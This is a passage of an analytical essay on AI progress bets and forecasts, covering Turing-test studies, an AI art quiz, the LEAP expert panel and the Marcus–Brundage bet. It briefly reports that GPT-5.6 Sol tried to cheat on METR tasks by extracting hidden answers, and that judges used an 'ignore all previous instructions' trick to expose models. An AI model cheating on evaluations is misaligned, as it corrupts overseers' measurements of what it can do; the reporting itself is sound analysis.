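| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Averaged over both groups, judges chose GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human 73% of the time, well above chance. Strictly speaking, this means the model was distinguishable from a person, since reversing the judges' verdicts would have given the right answer 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen think GPT-4.5 matched people's expectations of a human better than real humans did. They suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well if somebody had also told them to play an introverted 19-year-old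 who uses slang.

The other results are less clear. Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if the rate at which judges pick it as the human isn't significantly below 50%, which makes passing easier in a small study. Workers recruited through Prolific picked GPT-4.5 without a persona only 42% of the time, but it passed because 76 games are too few to distinguish 42% from 50%. It clearly failed among students, who picked it 28% of the time.

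Students were harder to fool than Prolific workers in every case. Student judges could ask about campus slang or lunch spots, which a fellow student would know but a model might not. But because the judges and witnesses in each game came from the same group, the experiment doesn't show whether students were better judges or were easier to recognize as human. Neither knowing more about language models nor using chatbots frequently made a consistent difference to accuracy.

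How judges questioned the witnesses may matter more. They made small talk in 61% of games. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or used a trick such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried this. These methods may work, or good judges may be more likely to think of them. If these methods work, a committee could make the test much harder by training its judges to use them.

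#### From fifteen minutes to two hours

Jones and Bergen conclude from the longer games that the five-minute result did not depend on time pressure. This is broadly right, since both models with a persona still passed. However, LLaMa's rate among Prolific workers fell from 65% to 56%, and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%. Neither fall is statistically significant on its own, but both are in the direction we would expect if extra time helps judges. GPT-5 also did worse in 15 minutes than GPT-4.5 had done in five, but this is weak evidence about the effect of time because the models are different.

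The bet requires two-hour interviews, eight times as long as the longest ones here. The 15-minute conversations had a median of 22 messages, so a two-hour interview at that pace would have about 176. That gives a model many more chances to contradict itself or forget what the judge told it. Jones and Bergen list tests of an hour or more, and tests with expert judges, as future work.

Their experiment also couldn't settle the bet, because Kurzweil wins only if a computer passes in a session that follows the agreed procedure. He or another committee member can call for a session before 2029, but must find the money for it, and the Long Now Foundation doesn't have to hold more than two early sessions.

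### Trials and forecasts

Researchers have since tried the test in other settings. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass in Finland, where the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, and the other three judges couldn't decide. This result is consistent with guessing, but with so few games the margin of error is about 17 points either way, so judges who could identify the model two times out of three might have produced the same result.

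Judges recognize machines more easily in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges assessed spoken dialogues and recognized conversations with a machine 84% of the time. This limits what a pass in text shows about passing for human in general, though it isn't a failure of Turing's test, since he insisted on typed answers to keep voices from affecting the verdict. Nine AI models tested as judges were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 73% for people, and several of them classified almost every dialogue as human.

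The largest of these projects goes beyond conversation. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges on six tasks, including captioning images, associating words and estimating colours. Testing each task separately can show where machines still differ from people, which a single verdict on a whole conversation can't.

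Most forecasters expect Kurzweil to win. Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and in late October 2025 the community forecast from 525 forecasters was 85%. Traders on the prediction market site Manifold were less sure in July 2025, when *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60%. Both figures predate the models of 2026, so opinion may have shifted towards Kurzweil since then.

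Metaculus users also forecast when an AI would first pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, meaning roughly that the judges know what to look for and try hard to find it. Their median date was May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. That implies a chance only a little above one half by the end of 2029, far below 85%. The forecasters weren't all the same people, but many may think the bet's test will be easier, since its rules don't require expert judges. In December 2025, Manifold's *AGI When?* had an expected date of 2032 for a high-quality adversarial test.

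As with the image bet, these forecasters are partly predicting how strict the judges will be. They also have to guess what the committee will do about the three trials.

### Fifty pictures

Scott Alexander, who won the image bet, applied Turing's idea to art. In 2024 he asked readers to classify fifty pictures as human or AI-generated, and about 11,000 did. Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* reports a median score of 60%, where guessing would give 50%.

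Alexander counted the AI pictures as passing, because people mistook them for human art 40% of the time on average and he took Turing's standard to be 30%. The pictures failed the stricter standard that judges should do no better than chance. The judges beat chance by 10 points, which is not luck with 11,000 judges, even if the fifty pictures aren't typical of all art.

The pictures weren't typical, because Alexander picked them to be hard to tell apart. He threw out AI pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands and avoided DALL-E's recognizable style. He also avoided human pictures with text or complicated poses, which AI handled badly. A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that the quiz wasn't really a Turing test, because a skilled human had chosen which AI pictures the judges saw. Others replied that Alexander had selected the human pictures too, and that the AI pictures were being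 compared with the work of famous painters.

The objection is stronger because Alexander's selection removed the mistakes that would have identified the machine, whereas in a conversation the machine has to avoid its own mistakes. His quiz is good evidence that the best AI pictures, chosen by a person, could pass for human work with most viewers, but it can't show how often an unsorted picture would.

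People also relied on misleading clues. They judged pictures in 19th-century styles to be human and pictures in digital styles to be AI, though Alexander had warned them not to. Most of them judged every Impressionist painting to be human except the one by Gauguin, which was the only one a human had painted. A machine can pass as human with such judges by using the right style, much as GPT-4.5 did by using slang.

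Professional artists did better than the typical viewer, scoring 66%, and those who also hated AI art scored 68%. Five people got 49 of the 50 right, which would almost never happen by chance, even among 11,000 guessers. Some of them may have recognized the famous paintings. Still, the pictures evidently contained clues that the typical viewer missed, and a friend of Alexander's who makes digital art could describe them. In an AI picture of an ancient gate, she pointed to ornaments that resembled nothing and arches that trailed off halfway. A panel of three people like her would have given a very different verdict from three average readers.

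### Intelligence or imitation

Turing raised the objection that his game is unfair to machines, and called it "a very strong one". He noted that a man pretending to be a machine would do badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. A machine might likewise fail the game because it did something that deserved to be called thinking but was very unlike human thought.

To pass, a machine may have to hide what it can do. Turing expected it to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic so that its accuracy wouldn't give it away. In his sample dialogue, a questioner asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds, the reply is 105,621, which is 100 too low, though Turing doesn't mention the error.

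Jones and Bergen also had to slow their programs down, by delaying each message. They found that judges were especially accurate when they picked a witness as the human because the witness didn't know something any AI should know. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, since AI can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people.

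Their results support him. Judges took GPT-4.5 for human 36% of the time without a persona and 73% of the time with one, although its underlying abilities were the same. Without a persona, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, which can do little more than follow a script. Some judges thought ELIZA was human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude. Comparing those two systems by these rates would show no progress between the 1960s, when ELIZA was written, and 2024, when GPT-4o was released. The OpenAI model that wrote the Yang–Mills proof might also fail to pass as human if it answered a physics question too fluently.

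Turing replied that the objection that an intelligent machine might fail the game doesn't matter if a machine passes, because he meant passing as a sufficient sign of intelligence. The game is hard because a judge can ask about almost anything and then follow up, which makes passing better evidence of intelligence. Turing compared this to an oral examination, which shows whether a student understands a subject or has learned the answers by heart. In his example, a witness has written a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a winter's day" would do as well. When the witness says that nobody wants to be compared to one, the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day.

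Kurzweil still defends the test on these grounds, provided it has "the right rules". In a book published years before Goostman, he predicted that people would announce passes too early and that experts would debunk them. He also predicted that machines would cross the real threshold long before everyone agreed they had, which means that a strict test gives a trustworthy result but gives it late.

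How far the verdict can be trusted depends on what the judges ask. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, judges tested knowledge or reasoning only 12% of the time, so most of those passes are weak evidence of either. Two hours is long enough for the kind of oral examination Turing described, and it would be hard to argue that a computer that got through several of them relied only on tricks. But judges could also spend the two hours on small talk, which the rules allow unless the committee instructs them otherwise.

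A win for Kapor would be much harder to interpret. It could mean that computers still lacked some important part of human intelligence, that nobody had trained one to make typing errors, or that a perfect imitator had ranked third by bad luck.

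## Asking a panel how fast AI has progressed overall

Turing replaced the vague question "Can machines think?" with a test. That is harder to do for the question of whether AI progressed slowly or rapidly between 2025 and 2030, because the answer depends on programming, novels, scientific research and household robots, and no single test covers them all. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has kept the vague question and plans to have a panel answer it.

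The institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports 339 experts on the panel: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The same monthly surveys also go to 60 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and to about 1,400 members of the public.

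### Three versions of 2030

In the first survey, participants read three long descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. The table shows part of each.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | About half of the jobs that take a person 8 hours | Almost all jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories, but novels need heavy rewriting | Novels that need ordinary editing | A novel good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
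| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely new solutions to difficult problems | Rapid improvements, with human assistants | Years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any US home, as fast as most people | Do the same anywhere in the world, and fix the plumbing |

An ability counts if any AI system has it, even if few people use that system. The system must cost no more than a professional's salary for the same amount of time, and it should usually be at least as reliable as the professional.

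Real progress probably won't match any one scenario exactly. AI might write excellent novels while robots still struggle with dishwashers. Under the instructions, panelists therefore choose the scenario that matches best overall. A panelist who sees less progress than the slow scenario describes still has to choose "slow".

The institute plans to ask LEAP panelists in December 2030 which scenario "best matches the level of AI capabilities progress to date". It asked participants to predict what percentage of the panelists would choose each one. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose "rapid" and 28% "slow", which leaves 49% for "moderate".

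These predictions depend on who is on the panel in 2030. The question described a panel with 40% computer scientists and 10% economists, but 22% of the 339 experts are computer scientists and 20% are economists. This difference may not matter much, because Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the expert groups' forecasts. Dropouts could matter more, because those still answering in 2030 may be unusually interested in AI, or unusually impressed by it. The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second.

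### Predicting what other people will say

The institute can count a vote and give prizes to the people who predicted it best. If it had simply asked each expert how likely rapid progress was, it could never have scored the answers, because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. LEAP does include one question of this kind, which the institute told participants it would never resolve. They estimate how large AI's impact will be by 2040, on a scale from a leading brand of windshield wipers to the rise of humans.

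Settling a question by what a future panel says is called intersubjective resolution. It draws on research into how to reward forecasters when there is no outcome to check. In 2017 Witkowski and colleagues described proxy scoring, which compares each forecast with a stand-in for the outcome, such as the combined estimate of other forecasters. Suppose a forecaster reports $r$, the stand-in turns out to be $Q$, and the penalty is the square of the difference. The expected penalty is

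$$E[(r-Q)^2] = (r - E[Q])^2 + \text{Var}(Q)$$

where $E[Q]$ is the average value the forecaster expects for $Q$, and $\text{Var}(Q)$ measures how uncertain $Q$ is. The forecaster can't do anything about the second term, so the best report is $r = E[Q]$. Somebody who thinks an event has a 40% chance, and trusts the crowd to be right on average, should therefore report 40%. The crowd can be noisy without spoiling this incentive. But if the same person expects the crowd to say 20%, the best report is 20%, and the scoring rewards her for hiding what she thinks.

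Reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, rewards forecasters for predicting the estimates of another group of skilled forecasters. If both groups are trying to be accurate, each forecaster's best guess at the other group's estimates should be close to their own best estimate of the truth. Murphy and colleagues cite evidence from Karger's work that similar combinations of expert forecasts proved accurate.

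Both methods work badly when good forecasters make the same mistake, as they have about AI. In 2025, the median LEAP expert predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 75% by the end of 2030. Todd (2026), a LEAP panelist, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had reached 94% by September 2026. He had been more optimistic than most, but had forecast only 32% for the end of 2026. Some experts quoted in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* think such misses should count as one big mistake, because AI's abilities tend to rise together. If the institute had scored FrontierMath forecasts only against one another, somebody who expected 94% would have lost points for a correct forecast.

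This problem affects the December 2030 vote less, because panelists will be describing what AI can already do. Murphy and colleagues class the vote as "ground truth", and use "intersubjective" for methods that score people against one another's forecasts. Their label makes sense in that the vote will establish what share of panelists chose "rapid". How accurately that share reflects AI's actual progress will depend on how well the panelists judge it.

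Researchers can also use a hypothetical panel. METR (2025) describes a pilot survey on whether AI research by AI could speed up progress. To give credit for improvements made after a model's basic training, the survey defined performance as what a "theoretical" panel of experts would conclude about the models' relative economic value after looking at benchmarks and other evidence. Experts gave a median 20% chance that the pace of progress on one measure would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. The definition lets people forecast something that no benchmark measures, but somebody would have to assemble a real panel to find out who was right.

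### Is 23% a probability?

Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. Two readers, Yarrow Bouchard and the pseudonymous titotal, objected that the institute had asked for a share of the vote, not a chance. These differ because a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that she will win.

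Imagine a forecaster who sees a 51% chance of such spectacular progress that every panelist says "rapid", and a 49% chance of so little that none of them does. She is sure that the share will be either 100% or 0%. Her best answer depends on the scoring rule:

| Her answer | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 51% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.49 | 0.49 |

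If she is scored by squared error, she should answer 51%, the average share she expects, even though she knows the share won't be 51%. If she is scored by absolute error, the same beliefs should lead her to answer 100%, because every step towards the likelier result slightly lowers her expected penalty. LEAP uses squared error for questions that, like this one, ask for a single number.

A second forecaster is certain that exactly 30% of the panelists will say "rapid", perhaps because she knows that 30% of them use the word generously. She should answer 30% under either rule. A third sees a 30% chance that everyone will say "rapid" and a 70% chance that nobody will. With squared errors, he should also answer 30%, even though he sees a 30% chance that most panelists will choose "rapid" and the second forecaster thinks that is impossible.

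An answer therefore equals the forecaster's own probability of rapid progress only in special cases, such as when she expects the panel to be both unanimous and right. Realistic panelists sometimes get it wrong. Suppose that 90% of them would say "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and 20% would say it even if progress weren't. A forecaster who gives rapid progress a probability $p$ should then answer

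$$0.9p + 0.2(1-p)$$

If $p$ is 23%, the best answer is 36%. If her answer is 23%, $p$ is only about 4%. The error rates are invented, so 4% isn't an estimate of what the experts believed, but the example shows that a vote share and a probability can differ greatly.

By early December 2025, the institute had changed the wording to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". This describes the question correctly, but we still don't know what the respondents meant. A footnote in the original report had described the question in a third way, as the probability that panelists would choose each scenario. As titotal argued, if the people who wrote the question could mix up these versions, so could the people who answered it, and one superforecaster said he had. Elsewhere in LEAP, Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in classrooms because forecasters had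 interpreted it in opposite ways. If most respondents gave their own probability of rapid progress, the report's original wording was closer to their beliefs than the corrected wording.

Ezra Karger, who works on LEAP, defended asking experts to predict the panel's answer, because an expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully predict what his colleagues will say. That is true, but a single number doesn't separate the expert's view of AI from his view of his colleagues. It would be better to ask for both, as titotal suggested, starting with each expert's own probability. The institute couldn't score that probability, but asking for it would have prevented this dispute.

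Karger also thought the mistake did not much affect the report's findings, which rested on many other questions. This question was one of 18, and nobody has shown that the others have the same fault. But it was the one most directly about how fast AI would progress.

### How slow is slow?

The new wording doesn't address another objection from Bouchard, that even the slow scenario involves a lot of progress. In it, AI can do half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and any well-defined chore that a competent assistant could finish in an hour. It can also plan and book a family holiday as well as a good travel agent. Bouchard thought this was close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do whatever people can do with their minds, and put the chance of it by 2030 well below 1 in 1,000. The scenario's assumptions about robots looked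 especially optimistic, because in late 2025 the community forecast on Metaculus put the first reliable general-purpose household robot in mid-2032.

Murphy and colleagues' summary described the slow scenario as a plateau at "close-to-current levels". People who expected almost no progress and people who expected everything in the slow column would both have had to predict votes for "slow", so the 28% doesn't distinguish between them. Presenting an ambitious scenario as the minimum may also have raised everyone's expectations.

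Wording can greatly change the answers. Bouchard pointed to an earlier survey by the same institute, in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when the question asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave examples of rare events, such as lightning strikes. One of the LEAP report's authors replied that very small probabilities are a special problem. That is probably right, and the 28% is unlikely to be wrong by anything like that factor. To find out how much the wording mattered, the institute would have to give some participants a version with a much more modest slow scenario.

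The same author defended the scenarios on practical grounds. He expected the panel to understand that "best matching" covers outcomes below the slow scenario and above the rapid one. Describing every possible outcome would have made the survey too long, and tired participants give worse answers. Other LEAP questions cover the extremes. He agreed that the report should include "best matching" when presenting the results.

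He also mentioned that some respondents thought in 2025 that the slow scenario had already come true, which other readers found astonishing. Bouchard thought AI almost certainly wouldn't be able to do what the scenario described by 2030. So they disagreed partly about what existing systems could already do.

Bouchard suggested some reasons why people read such descriptions differently. One reader may take "can write a story" to mean any story, while another takes it to mean a story that people would want to read. Readers may set different standards of reliability, as Marcus and Wildeford did for METR's graph. Some may also treat the list of abilities as complete, while others treat it as a sample of many more. The institute's rules on cost and reliability reduce this ambiguity, but the institute says that what counts as reliable depends on the context.

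These differences could easily affect the vote. In December 2030, two panelists might have used the same AI systems for years and still choose different scenarios. The institute could find out how serious this problem is by having panelists vote every year on the present state of AI and measuring their agreement, as researchers do with expert graders. It tested versions of the question with a section on current abilities, but longer surveys have the drawback he described.

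Panelists asked for the "best matching" scenario must also decide how much each ability counts. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics by October 2026, so it has clearly passed the slow scenario there. A panelist who cares most about research might already rule out "slow", while one who cares most about robots might not.

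### The panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked about the panel's opinion in a better way, by asking for the probability of a definite event. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the eighth wave of LEAP, from April and May 2026, which asked how likely it is that more than half of the panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The forecaster who expected either all of the panel or none of it to choose "rapid" would answer a question of this form with 51%, and the one who was certain that 30% would choose it would answer 0%.

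The institute also gave a much more specific definition than the 2025 scenarios had. A commercially available system has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists could still disagree about whether a system meets this definition, but it would leave less room for disagreement.

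The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree by 2100. Participants also gave a year, assuming that it happens, and the experts' median was 2050. Someone who gave exactly these two answers would see a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 (half of 80%), so the 2050 median doesn't mean an even chance of AGI by then. If the experts' later dates are also used, the chance would reach 50% only in the late 2050s.

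The eighth wave repeated the question about AI's impact by 2040. Among experts who had also answered it in 2025, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a scale where 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89. Across all participants, 15% raised their estimate by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one, so some people's views changed much more than the averages did. Asking the same people again is a good way to find out whether their opinions have changed, but nobody can score these answers, so the change isn't evidence that the newer estimates are better.

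Some researchers now report probabilities for such scenarios. *How fast is AI going to develop?*, an investment newsletter, summarizes a 2026 study by Karger and colleagues, which covered 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. It gives each group's estimated probability for three scenarios of AI progress by 2030. The groups gave fairly similar answers, though superforecasters leaned more towards slow progress. Respondents disagreed much more about what rapid progress would do to the economy.

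LEAP has also started to ask for forecasts that assume one of its scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked participants, in May and June 2026, how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population. They answered once assuming slow progress by 2030 and once assuming rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the next wave, which asked about possible benefits under the same two assumptions. The table gives the median expert's answers.

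| Forecast | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |

This avoids the confusion between votes and probabilities, because nobody has to predict what the panel will say. But the answers still depend on how people read the scenarios. If one expert takes slow progress to mean AI like that of 2025 and another takes it to mean a large advance on that, they are estimating risks under different conditions.

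The gaps between the columns also don't necessarily show what faster AI would cause. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* uses elections as an example. If a bad economy makes voters elect the opposition, the economy is likely to be bad after the opposition wins, even if the opposition did nothing to harm it. Similarly, a world with rapid AI progress might also have more investment or weaker regulation, and some of the extra risk could come from those.

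The institute will also need to know which scenario came true before it can check these forecasts. The vote in December 2030 could decide that, but it may not produce a clear winner. If 40% of the panel choose "moderate", 35% "rapid" and 25% "slow", the institute will have to decide whether 40% is enough.

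## Wording a bet so that it can be settled

The Forecasting Research Institute can publish a split vote without naming a winner, but a bet has to end with somebody paying, so its terms need to cover cases that a survey can leave open. On December 30, 2024, Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide. Marcus staked $2,000 and Brundage $20,000, odds of 10 to 1, with all the money going to charity. Both men think that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

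Some of the tasks date from 2022, when Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2029 and Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) lists five tasks, of which AI had to manage three. Other people raised the pool to $500,000, but Musk didn't reply. The new bet leaves out one of the five, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because Marcus and Brundage didn't want the result to depend on robots. It also makes the film task harder. In 2022 AI only had to watch films and say accurately what was going on, but now it must also know when to laugh and summarize the film without spoilers.

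### Answer keys and taste

| Task | What people can check | What the judges must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film | Characters, plot, invented details | Whether the AI knows when to laugh |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Characters, plot | Whether it grasps what the text only implies |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | Facts | Whether they are as good as those in the New York Times |
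| Learn a new video game within hours | Whether it solves the puzzles | How many games amount to "almost any" |
| Write legal briefs | Whether the cited cases exist | Whether the argument is persuasive |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Whether the program passes tests | Whether the program was hard enough to write |
| Turn published proofs into code that a computer can check | Whether the computer accepts the code | Whether the code proves the same theorem |
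| Write "Pulitzer-caliber" books | Very little | Literary quality |
| Write "Oscar-caliber" screenplays | Very little | Dramatic quality |
| Make "Nobel-caliber" discoveries | Whether the result is correct | Whether it shifts a paradigm |

Judging the books and screenplays is a matter of taste, and judging the discoveries depends on what experts consider important. There are only seven other tasks, so Brundage can't win without at least one of these three, however well AI does on tasks with an answer key.

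A reader of Marcus and Brundage suggested a test for the books and screenplays. Judges would get works they had never read, some by AI and some by prizewinning humans, and the AI would pass if they grouped its work with the prizewinners'. Such blind judging would be much better than asking a panel whether a book by a machine deserves a Pulitzer. But even a favourable verdict might not persuade a sceptic. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Fall of Award-Winning Literature* discusses a short story that won the Caine Prize for African Writing in October 2026, and that an AI detector then classified as machine-written. The author's agency says the work is his own, and the organizers are investigating. The essay's writer believes the detector and concludes that the judges had poor taste, not that AI had become a great writer.

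### What the terms have to fix

Marcus and Brundage use "reliably" for the novels and the code but don't give an error rate. They also don't limit the number of attempts. One reader objected that a single legal brief without invented cases could be a fluke. Extra attempts make a fluke more likely, as they did in the image bet, but that bet limited them to ten.

The size of a task doesn't determine its difficulty either. Another reader pointed out that an operating system kernel is far harder to write than a copy of Substack, the site where the bet appeared. The reader added that 10,000 lines in one programming language can express hundreds of times as much logic as 10,000 lines in another. A bettor who wants a big program to count as a success should name the program in the bet.

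The amount of human help in a work is hard to establish afterwards. *hurtling through 2026* scores a prediction that AI would make a decent visual novel (a simple story game) with two hours of play from a one-paragraph prompt. Two AI models answered that this had probably come true, citing visual novels on the games shop Steam that are advertised as almost entirely AI-made. The forecaster suspected that most of these had taken more human work than one prompt. Marcus and Brundage allow "little or no human involvement" in the books, screenplays and discoveries, so the judges would also need a record of how each one was made.

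Software around a model can also change its score. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a custom setup that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. With the standard setup, which deletes that reasoning after every move, it scored 62.7%. A bet with a pass mark of 80% could therefore be settled either way unless its terms specified the setup. The standard setup is fairer for comparing companies, but the custom one is closer to how a person plays, since people remember what they have just tried.

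Marcus and Brundage allow some tailoring to each task, but not ten completely separate systems. Without that rule, Brundage could win with ten specialist programs, which would be poor evidence of general intelligence. The rule doesn't make clear whether ten copies of one model, each trained further for its own task, count as one system or ten, and the judges may decide how general the winner has to be.

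#### Shown or only feasible

Companies may never build a system for a task that earns no money, so Marcus and Brundage ask whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost. They suggest a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. Asking about feasibility keeps Brundage from losing only because nobody tried. Without the limit, a success that took a billion dollars and a thousand engineers could count.

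However, the clause makes the bet much harder to judge. Testing all ten tasks at the full allowance would cost $10 million in computing alone, to settle a bet with $22,000 at stake. Unless somebody runs the tests for another reason, the panel will have to estimate what a system could have done. The clause also needs to specify what the ten person-weeks are for. Marcus and Brundage seem to have meant work such as connecting a model to research tools. Letting people use the time to rewrite the model's novel would defeat the purpose of the bet.

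#### The deadline and the evidence

The tasks must be feasible by the end of 2027, but the judges can take months to decide. The terms don't specify whether the judges can use evidence that appears in those months, or how they should treat a system that a company has built but not released. The second omission could easily matter, because Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that safety concerns made OpenAI abandon its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Such a model exists, as the bet requires, but the panel couldn't try it without the company's help.

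Naming the source of evidence in advance removes some of these problems. *AI and Its Consequences* gives a 90% chance that, by the end of March 2027, AI agents will be able to do software tasks that take people eight hours or more, with a success rate of at least 50%. It names METR's or other public evaluations as the evidence. But a named source may give more than one answer. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* describes METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which tried to cheat on some tasks by extracting hidden answers. METR estimated that the model could do tasks of about 11 hours half the time if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are excluded, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. All three are above eight hours, so the prediction would come true on any of them, but the outcome of a bet on 24 hours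 would depend on how cheating is counted.

A source can also disappear. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the standard programming benchmark, because many of its problems were faulty and models had seen the answers. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation five months later. Anyone betting on future scores on either test would have needed a rule for missing evidence. The simplest rule is that an event counts as not having happened unless a specified kind of proof appears by a set date. This favours the sceptic, but the other side can ask for better odds. Marcus and Brundage's bet has no such rule, so if the panel can't tell whether a task is feasible, it will have to decide who bears the burden of proof.

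### Twenty proofs out of twenty

Marcus and Brundage changed one task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. In the original version, AI had to convert "arbitrary" proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check. That wording was probably too broad, because a published proof often relies on theorems from other papers. If nobody has put those theorems into a formal library, an AI might have to convert a long chain of earlier work before it could start on the proof itself.

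Litt discussed the problem with Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who had framed the task. Under the amended terms, a test proof may cite only theorems and definitions that are already in formal libraries, or that can be traced back to them by reading at most $N$ more pages. The AI must successfully convert the proofs in all 20 test papers, which come from different areas of mathematics.

The new wording sets a definite sample and pass mark, and it covers several areas instead of one. The pass mark is very strict. If an AI has a 90% chance with each paper, independently of the others, its chance of getting all 20 right is $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. For an even chance of passing, it would need about a 97% chance with each paper. A published proof may contain a mistake that makes it impossible to convert as written, so the AI would fail because of a human's error. The terms still don't specify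 who picks the papers, and they give $N$ as "TBA", but the judges have the final say on all of these issues.

### The arithmetic of eight out of ten

Requiring eight tasks instead of all ten means that one badly worded task won't decide the bet. It also makes the chance of winning hard to guess. If each task has the same chance $p$ of success, and the results are independent, the chance of at least eight successes is

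$$P(\text{8 or more}) = 45p^8(1-p)^2 + 10p^9(1-p) + p^{10}$$

The coefficients 45 and 10 are the numbers of ways the AI can fail exactly two tasks and exactly one task. With $p$ at 80%, the three terms are 30%, 27% and 11%, which add up to about 68%.

| Chance of each task | Eight or more, if independent | Eight or more, if all ten succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 50% |
| 60% | 17% | 60% |
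| 80% | 68% | 80% |
| 90% | 93% | 90% |

The tasks aren't independent, because a better model would probably do better on most of them. When each task is unlikely or uncertain, this correlation helps Brundage a lot, since he needs many successes at once. When each task has an 80% chance, the effect is smaller and can go either way. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast, giving each task a 90% chance, or slow, giving each a 70% chance. The average is still 80%, but the chance of eight or more successes falls slightly, to 66%.

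Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance in January 2025, based on 54 forecasters. They may still have expected considerable progress, because if the tasks were independent and equally hard, 17% would be consistent with expecting six successes out of ten. The tasks aren't equally hard, though. If AI were certain to do the seven more checkable tasks and had a 20% chance at each of the other three, Brundage would win 49% of the time if those three were independent, but only 20% of the time if AI always did either all three or none. The judges could cause such a correlation, because a panel with very high standards might reject the book, the screenplay and the discovery alike.

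### The ten tasks in December 2026

The published terms name no judges, and Marcus told a reader that he wouldn't be one. By December 2026 there was no sign that the two men had announced a panel or that anyone had ruled on a task. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote in September that the new model was impressive but that he expected plenty of problems with open-ended work. gleem, in *On Progress Toward AGI*, quotes Marcus as saying that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded on any of the ten tasks. Marcus is a party to the bet, and he made this remark before OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof.

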